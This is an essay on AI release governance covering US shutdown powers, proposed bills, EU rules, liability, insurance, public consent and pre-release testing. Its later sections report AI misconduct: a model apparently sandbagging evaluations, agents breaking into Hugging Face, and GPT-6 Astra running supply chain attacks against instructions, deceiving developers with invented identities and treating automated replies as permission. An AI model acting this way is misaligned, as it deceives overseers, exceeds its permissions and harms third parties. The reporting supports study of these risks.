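The government showed the public no evidence. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary. The letter followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern, and it is unclear whether any independent expert had checked Amazon's claim. According to Sexton, the government had not systematically assessed Fable 5 or determined that it was more dangerous than other models.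 The government also didn't explain why it later lifted the restrictions.

Anthropic had no obvious route of appeal. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court. That may be why Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, claimed that the government had no such power. Legion relied partly on the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance.

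Customers around the world lost a service they had built into their work, with no warning and no date for its return. Nobody has published an estimate of the total loss. The shutdown showed that a government can stop a frontier model within hours, which supporters of a blocking power want it to be able to do. But without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm.

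### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to selected organisations, apparently at the government's request. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restricted rollout lasted two weeks and included roughly 100 approved organisations. The government published no criteria for choosing them.

In this case the government used no formal legal power. De Mooy thinks developers probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them. They had just seen what happened to Fable 5. The government gave no public reasons for the limits, and OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. Smaller firms and researchers not on the list could not contest their exclusion. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a two-week restriction affects about 8% of that period.

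The executive order required agencies to design the framework for reviewing models by 1 August, and they met that deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that month that the White House still hadn't released it. Developers that haven't seen the framework have to plan their releases without knowing what evidence they would need or whether they could appeal.

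### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, no federal law in force gave an agency a general power to approve or refuse frontier models. The administration was relying instead on companies' promises. On 3 December, officials met the signatories of the White House accord, who agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The signatories also aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments lets the government stop a release.

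Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear how they will approach AI.

### Proposals for a formal blocking power

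In June, Amodei compared advanced models with aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed a law to regulate them. Models above some level of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if tests by a qualified third party showed unacceptable risk.

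In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposal would also let regulators block training and internal deployment, as Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Developers would assess the risks before starting either. They could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models for 60 to 90 days. The law would also stop them from training or deploying models past set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

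Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Others thought it was too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Democratic congressman Greg Casar wrote on social media that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward the main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It grew out of their broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Both rely on independent verification organisations, the licensed private auditors that California also plans to certify. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict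 the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that neither proposal requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. He wants either CAISI or licensed auditors to be required to make that decision.

A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a system after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

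Rasser proposes a new agency that would review models within 30 days before release. For an urgent threat, it could conduct a 72-hour emergency review and then impose temporary restrictions.

American companies can usually ask a court to overturn a federal agency's order, and the table is based on the assumption that they could do the same for orders under the two bills.

| Proposal | Trigger | Time limits | What would justify a block | Appeal |
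|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Computing power, then test results | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve later ones | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas, or capabilities that outrun safeguards | Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, with no route named in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Auditor reports within 72 hours | Imminent catastrophic risk | Ordinary court challenge |
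| Great American AI Act (draft) | Training above 10²⁶ operations | No mandatory release decision | No general test for release | No release decision to appeal |
| Sexton | Computing power and capability | Any block must be temporary | The model fails a review of whether it is safe to release | Decisions reversible where possible |
| Rasser | Frontier models that raise security questions | 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency | An independently validated finding, with the burden of proof on the government | Courts |
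| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million, and $500 million in revenue if offered to others | Company reports an incident within 15 days | A serious incident | Ordinary court challenge |

### Which models a law would reach

Computing power is a convenient trigger for review because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take half that next year and escape review. De Mooy adds that a developer can also make a model more capable after the main training run without crossing the threshold. She would use computing power only to decide which models to examine, then test what each one can do.

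The Kill Switch Act has a different gap, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that break-in, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's November plan both cover models before release, so they deal better with internal use.

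### How much the government would have to prove

The standard of proof matters most when evidence is incomplete. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, could deliberately do badly on tests without OpenAI detecting it. The FRONTIER Act would have required an auditor to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and Astra's skill at hiding its abilities would probably not have been enough. Rasser's agency would have needed a validated finding of danger, but this evidence mainly showed that the tests were less reliable. A reviewer who had to answer Sexton's question, "Is this model safe to release?", could have refused approval because nobody could be sure it was.

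A demanding standard of evidence protects developers from blocks based on speculation, but it also lets through models that nobody knows how to test. One solution would be to vary the standard with the length of the block. The agency could delay a release for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, to give reviewers time to investigate, but would need an independently validated finding to extend the delay.

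An agency with 30 days to review a model would still need access long before the developer finished it, since METR's largest review inside Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Developers may also write reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework for California's law alongside its own policy. He worries that a company could easily game mandatory risk reports, and he wants Anthropic to explain how testing and audits would be enforced.

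### Whether the government would have to count benefits

As their authors or reporters describe them, none of these proposals requires an official to estimate what people lose when the government blocks a model. Amodei's proposal and the FRONTIER Act base the decision on risk, and Sexton's proposal bases it on safety. They are closer to a fixed limit on risk than to the Food and Drug Administration's comparison of benefits and risks.

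Officials could account for some of a model's benefits indirectly. Rasser wants remedies in proportion to the problem, so a narrow flaw might require only a repair and monitoring. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Both ideas preserve some benefits while restricting the most dangerous uses, but officials would still need a way to choose when no partial restriction would be enough.

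The Fable 5 shutdown can illustrate a fuller comparison. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a model provides $3 billion of benefit a month and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Switching the model off for 18 days would lose $1.8 billion of benefit, so the shutdown would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.18 percentage points, or about 1 in 560. The government would not need exact figures, but it could say what benefits it expected people to lose and why it considered the risk worse. Supporters of a fixed limit would still reject this calculation for harms such as a pandemic.

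### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a formal power to remove models from its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and run its own tests. If necessary, it can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

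The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American bills, so it covers smaller models. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, which gives a developer some basis to argue that the loss of a useful model outweighs a modest risk.

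The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission before release. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, so the Commission may learn about the model before release. But the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model applies mainly once the model is on the market. That power works reasonably well for hosted models but much less well for published weights. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably has little control over purely internal use. The case for a power to block models in advance is therefore strongest for published weights and internal deployment.

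### Licensing without a published standard

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, accepts that the risks are serious, but in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* he criticised the government's methods. He argued in June that the voluntary order had in practice created compulsory licences, and that nobody, including the administration, knew how a company could get one. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard they were comfortable with.

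That forecast was too pessimistic. Fable 5 returned within weeks, the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. But Ball was right that developers had no public standard to work towards. He also doubted that the government could write a good one, because the officials making decisions had no frontier AI experience. The administration had hired an expert to run CAISI and dismissed him within days.

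Ball also pointed to the drawbacks. Developers recover much of their training costs in the few months before rivals catch up, and they are building data centres expecting to sell worldwide. He argued that they also need experience with many real users to improve their safeguards. He noted that he wasn't speaking for OpenAI. OpenAI would benefit from faster approvals, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

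De Mooy addresses the missing standard most directly. For decades, the American government has published export limits on things such as encryption strength while keeping its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish which abilities trigger a review and how long it lasts, but keep the test questions classified. She wants every review to end in one of five ways: approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Limited deployment would also partly address Ball's concern about learning, since developers could improve their safeguards with a smaller group of users first.

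### Advantages for the largest companies

A licensing system can protect the companies it is supposed to control. The White House previewed its framework with a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that knows the rules can prepare its evidence during training, while a newcomer may discover a problem only when its model is finished. The list of organisations approved for GPT-5.6 may have given large customers a similar advantage.

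Even public rules can favour incumbents, because Anthropic can easily afford a $5 million review but a university might not be able to. The bills address this partly by exempting smaller developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that duties under the FRONTIER Act would increase with the developer's size. But a small company may build a dangerous model. If the government paid for tests, it could examine such a model without driving its developer out of business.

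Developers of open-weight models would face another disadvantage, because they can't start by releasing a model to a few trusted users. Fair rules can't remove this disadvantage, but they can require reviewers to compare an open model with the open models people already have, so that it isn't held back for risks it doesn't add.

### Political misuse

The Fable 5 order raised suspicion that the government was punishing a company it disliked. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. A senior Pentagon official had publicly called Amodei "a liar". Sexton asks whether the government would have reacted the same way to a similar flaw in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says had comparable abilities. No public evidence proves retaliation, but the suspicion was hard to dismiss because the government didn't give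 its reasons.

Rasser sees the risk of political misuse as a reason to give the government a formal power to block models, though people who fear such misuse often oppose one. He points out that the government shut down Fable 5 without a formal power, and argues that a powerful company was able to influence the outcome because no trusted body was responsible for checking its claim. The agency he proposes would have leaders with fixed terms, protected funding and a duty to publish written findings. Courts could review its restrictions, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

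Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four named risks, so that an official couldn't block a model because of the political views in its answers. Licensed auditors would provide another check, but under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would still decide whether to act on their warnings. Fixed terms for its leaders may not protect an agency either. The Trump administration has argued in court that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies despite limits set by Congress. Published evidence and a quick route to court would probably offer better protection, since both would still work if the president replaced the agency's leaders.

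### An official's incentive to refuse

An official can expect far more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one. Suppose a wrong approval would do L times as much damage as a wrong delay, and let q be the chance that the model is dangerous. Blocking does less expected harm when

q × L > (1 − q), or q > 1/(1 + L).

If wrongly approving a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe one, the official should block any model with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. But an official who expects 200 times as much blame for a wrong approval as for a wrong delay will block any model with more than about a 0.5% chance. That official will block models with a risk between 0.5% and 5%, even though the public would be better off having them.

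De Mooy proposes letting the release go ahead automatically when the review period ends. An official who wanted to stop it would have to cite a legal power and give reasons, so doing nothing would no longer be the safe choice. Rasser's rule that the government must prove its case would have a similar effect. An agency could also publish how many models it delayed and for how long, which would make the downsides of caution easier to see.

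If an agency doesn't have the money and staff to finish its reviews, an automatic release deadline will let dangerous models through unexamined, while a requirement to approve every release will hold up safe ones. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. If it spent all of that on examining 20 models, it would have $750,000 for each. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits alone to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which would be at least $5 million per model.

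## The case for leaving the decision to users, courts and the public

Giving the decision to a chief executive, a review board or a licensing agency would let a few people decide for everyone else. Critics of all three have proposed two alternatives. One is to let users choose which models to rely on and have courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. The other is to ask the public for its consent.

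### Open release as the default

Ben Brooks argued in an AI Frontiers commentary on gpt-oss that open models should be allowed by default. He thinks the confidence behind a risk estimate matters as much as the estimate. By that standard, a figure such as 100,000 extra expected deaths a year from open weights wouldn't justify a restriction, because its own author called it quite uncertain.

Brooks also thinks people put too much faith in safeguards inside the model, because many other people and businesses can prevent harm. If someone uses a downloaded model to plan a bombing, a fertiliser seller can still refuse the order and a bank can block the payment. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what customers order.

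The benefits of open models also depend on many people. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Brooks uses the term "digital feudalism" for the alternative, in which everyone rents the best models from a few companies.

He would still let governments restrict software that has no plausible lawful use. If necessary, he would also require frontier developers to get outside tests before a release, share the results with government and record the reasons for their decision. The developers would still decide whether to release the model.

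The main difficulty with this rule is that evidence against publishing a model's weights has to exist before the release, whereas a government can wait for evidence that people are misusing a hosted model and then have it switched off. Brooks also wrote in 2025 that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have since found serious software flaws that nobody had reported, so a government could now make a much stronger case against publishing a model like them. Barriers outside the model are also weaker for hacking than for bomb-making, because a hacker doesn't have to buy materials such as fertiliser.

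Users can punish a developer only for harms they notice and care about. A law firm will drop a model that invents court cases, but it has little reason to drop one that serves it well and also helps strangers commit fraud. The fraud victims can't punish the developer by leaving, because they aren't its customers.

### Rules for uses instead of models

Governments could leave models alone and regulate what people do with them. A medical regulator would set standards for AI that reads scans, and a bank regulator for AI that approves loans. Developers could then release models without permission, and each regulator would deal with risks it already understands.

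In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such rules can burden more people than rules for developers do. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A bank might reasonably write an impact assessment for its loan software, but the bill defined the decisions it covered so broadly that an employer might have needed one to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

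Rules about how models are used also work poorly against some of the worst dangers. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, a hospital that buys it probably can't detect the problem and certainly can't retrain the model. To write such rules, lawmakers would have to foresee which of a model's thousands of uses are dangerous.

### Making developers pay

Liability leaves the release decision with the developer but makes it pay for resulting harm. Under *negligence*, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* the developer pays even if it was careful. In *The limits of liability*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, because third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. He favours strict liability.

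Strict liability would make the developer apply the expected-value rule with its own money. If it expected to earn $4 billion from a model and pay $5 billion in damages, it would add safeguards or hold the model back. No official would have to work out what the model can do, and the developer would lose money if it fooled itself about the danger.

However, a developer doesn't collect all the benefit of its model. Suppose a model has $4 billion in total benefits, of which the developer earns $1 billion, and its expected harm is $2 billion. Society would gain $2 billion from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion, so it would withhold the model.

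This problem is worst for open weights, which earn their developers little directly. Brooks objects to state proposals that would make developers liable for misuse by third parties, because a developer that has published its weights can't control who uses them. Spreading out the decision through liability therefore conflicts with spreading it out through open weights, because developers will be less willing to publish if they have to pay more for misuse.

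Illinois legislators have proposed both narrowing and expanding developers' liability. SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" on two conditions. According to PPC Land (2026), one is that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, so ordinary carelessness would not remove the protection. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

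US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards for an agent they had reason to know could hack. OpenAI would struggle to claim it didn't know this about Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop a developer, so a judge might act before any harm occurred.

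Courts would then have to decide what "reasonable" means. Senate negotiators faced the same problem in September, when they discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters could not determine what would qualify (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

### When damages exceed a company's assets

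A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster by d, the disaster would cost H, and the developer has assets of A. Then

value of the safeguard to the public = d × H,

value of the safeguard to the developer = d × (the smaller of H and A).

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the developer has $200 billion, and a filter cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the filter is worth $5 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the developer. If the filter costs $3 billion, the developer won't install it, even if a court would certainly rule against the company after a disaster.

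The decision to release is distorted in the same way. Without the filter, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $2 billion, so it would release a model that earned it $3 billion.

Lawsuits could not compensate people for some disasters, which Weil called "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. These include human extinction, any disaster that stops the courts from working, and disasters too expensive for any company or insurance policy to cover. A million deaths at $10 million each, for example, would come to $10 trillion. A developer can expect to pay no damages for extinction, however likely its model is to cause it.

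### Insurance and minimum capital

Compulsory insurance would put more money at risk. In the example, the $3 billion filter pays for itself only if at least $600 billion is at stake ($3 billion divided by 0.005). The developer has $200 billion, so it would need another $400 billion of cover. The insurer would also have to notice the filter and lower the premium for it. An insurer has good reason to inspect safeguards, because it pays if they fail.

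Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. The amount of cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer whose model crossed a capability threshold would then have to buy more insurance rather than stop the release.

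Insurance works only alongside liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* when the group suggested insurance as a policy tool. If a company never has to compensate its victims, its insurer has no liability risk to price and so can't reward care with a lower premium.

Insurers would also be able to block releases. If the law required $400 billion of cover and nobody would sell it, the developer couldn't release the model, although no official had refused permission. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so they might refuse to cover safe models along with dangerous ones.

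A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. With $600 billion in reserve, the developer in the example would install the filter even without an insurer. The rule would also stop a company from moving a dangerous model into a subsidiary with almost no assets. But the reserve would have to be held in assets that keep their value after a disaster, such as government bonds. Most of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profit, which a disaster could destroy in a day. Only the richest companies could hold such a reserve, so the rule would shut out university laboratories and small open-weight developers.

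### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of disasters that nobody can insure against before one happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

Suppose that one kind of failure causes 1,000 small accidents for every $10 trillion disaster, and that the developer could pay only $200 billion after the disaster. The other $9.8 trillion would go unpaid. Spreading that amount over the 1,000 accidents would add $9.8 billion to the ordinary damages for each one. The developer would then face the full expected cost of its model while it could still pay.

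The amount depends entirely on the ratio of accidents to disasters, which a jury would have to estimate before any disaster had happened. At 100 accidents per disaster, the right figure would be $98 billion. Nobody has used punitive damages this way, and a developer could argue that they violated its constitutional right to due process. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how hard the estimate would be. The same behaviour could plausibly shut down a power grid, but nobody knows how many such break-ins to expect before one does.

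Weil accepts that his proposal fails if a danger gives no warning. He also names cases that ordinary lawsuits can't handle. Voters misled by AI-written propaganda would struggle to prove who harmed them and by how much. A foreign developer may have no assets in the victims' country, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. Liability therefore works best for harms like a hospital hack, where the victim can trace the cause and the company can pay.

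### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that applies to companies instead of models or uses. It could, for example, cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards general-purpose AI.

They chose this trigger partly because it is hard to define what counts as a new model. A developer can retrain an old model, connect several together or run one for longer on each question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could write better code than many larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with too little computing power to fall under California's proposed law of that year.

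Under this approach, covered developers might have to report at regular intervals any new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found in their models. Between these reports, they would also have to disclose major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether the company called the decision a release, an update or a new kind of training.

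One argument for regulating AI companies as a whole is that they resemble banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight, so regulators watch the whole bank. A hosted AI model is closer to the bank's product, since its safety depends on monitoring, updates and protection against theft. A law covering the whole company could also address careless handling of research secrets, or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

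This approach would deal with internal use better than any law that begins at release, but it doesn't settle who decides. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options from simple disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants, and say they may disagree about which is best. A spending trigger would also miss smaller firms if their cheaper models became able to help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that.

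Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would give courts a role in the decision. The bill is based on a framework for the largest developers, which covers a company with very large models if its AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or its AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. A judge is more independent than a commerce secretary, but would depend on experts to explain the evidence, and they might disagree.

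### Public consent to superintelligence

Courts can compensate people after a disaster, but compensation doesn't mean those people agreed to the risk. Someone who objects to being exposed to a risk of death won't be satisfied by the promise that their family could sue.

This objection is central to a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right. The statement doesn't specify how much support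 would count as strong or who would measure it.

OpenAI's leaders have also said that the public should have a say. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight. On 30 November 2026, Altman proposed limits on AI's intelligence and wrote that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.

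But he didn't propose a way for society to decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan relies on standards agreed among companies and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI wrote in June that it wanted power to be broadly distributed, but access to a model doesn't give people a vote on whether anyone should build it.

### Surveys and citizens' panels

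The Future of Life Institute released a poll of about 2,000 US adults with its statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. An overlapping 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo.

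With a random sample of that size, chance would move the results by only about two percentage points, but the wording could matter much more. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the institute's description of the status quo as "fast, unregulated development". Someone who wanted fast development with a few rules would have had no reason to choose that option. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he apparently counted people who were unsure as opponents. The 64% is a better measure of how many want to wait.

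In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 US adults in spring 2025, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. These answers are stronger evidence than answers to a question about safety alone, because respondents had to choose between safety and speed. But "more slowly" is vague, and respondents might answer differently if the question described patients waiting three more months for a drug.

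Deliberative polls are meant to solve this by giving people information and time to discuss it. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave, including whether they should seem human. Most participants in each country thought AI had a positive effect. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result.

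These projects show that ordinary people can help write rules for AI and that a developer can use those rules. Participants weren't asked whether a company should release a dangerous model, so the projects offer little evidence about what an informed public would accept.

### Consent to one release, or to the rules

If five developers each release four models a year, the public would face a decision every 18 days. A citizens' assembly can't work that fast. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion between late 2016 and spring 2017, and the referendum followed in May 2018. By then, a frontier model would have had several successors. An assembly also couldn't publish the evidence if the evidence included unrepaired flaws in hospital software.

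A poll would be quicker, but few respondents would know anything about the model, so their answers would mostly reflect how they felt about AI or the company at the time.

Public consent is more practical for the rules than for each model. A citizens' assembly could consider how large a chance of mass death is tolerable, whether benefits may ever justify exceeding that limit, and which capabilities should rule out publishing a model's weights. These questions depend more on values than on test results, and the answers could last for a year or two while reviewers applied them to each model. The assembly would have to set specific limits, because if it required only "sufficient" safeguards, whoever interpreted that word would be making the decision.

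A few decisions could still go directly to the public through an assembly, such as whether to try to build superintelligence or to publish the weights of a model with Critical capabilities. A six-month wait for the assembly would be short compared with how long the consequences could last. Any approval should expire when a model exceeds the capabilities the assembly considered.

Even then, an American assembly could consent only for Americans, though people in Kenya would face the same pandemic or superintelligence. An international assembly would represent more of the people affected, but its decision would bind developers only if their governments agreed to enforce it.

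## Whether harms and benefits can be measured before release

A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk is tolerable, but it would still need an estimate of how much risk a particular model poses, as would a chief executive, review board or licensing agency. Testers have become fairly good at finding out what a new model can do. They are much worse at predicting how much harm people will do with it, and developers publish far less about how much good it will do.

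### The same test on successive models

The most direct way to measure what a new model adds is to give it and its predecessor the same test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did this with GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left an internet connection on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. AISI recorded whether each model left the exercise to mount a *supply chain attack*, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other programs rely on.

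Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so customers would see lower rates.

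The rates also depend on how testers word the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes earlier AISI results in which Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Comparing two models under the same instructions is therefore more informative than either model's rate alone.

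OpenAI compared Astra and Sol in a more ordinary setting and got the opposite result. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had each model write a new final response to each one. An automated monitor checked these responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or bypassing security controls. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

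Both results can be correct, because AISI's exercises tempted the models to cheat and most coding tasks don't. To tell which model is more dangerous overall, a reviewer would need to know how often each situation occurs. Suppose that a share s of real tasks resembles AISI's exercises, and that the rates from both tests carry over to real use. Astra then misbehaves more often than Sol if

s × (29.2% − 6.3%) > (1 − s) × (0.135% − 0.063%),

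which is true when s is above about 1 in 320. If a supply chain attack does ten times as much damage as the other kinds of misbehaviour, Astra is more harmful once s passes about 1 in 3,200. Neither test measures s.

### How quickly tests become too easy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

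Sol succeeded far less often on the test than the two Astra models, which succeeded every time. The success rate therefore can't distinguish the Astra models from each other, but time and cost can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A lower cost would let an attacker try more targets.

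It is hard to tell what these results mean for a real company. The simulated network had no security staff, AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with better software around them or a human guide. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. By the time AISI published the results, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for about three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks.

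Other testers have measured large differences between model generations. The security firm Irregular had models attack current software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easier challenges rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%.

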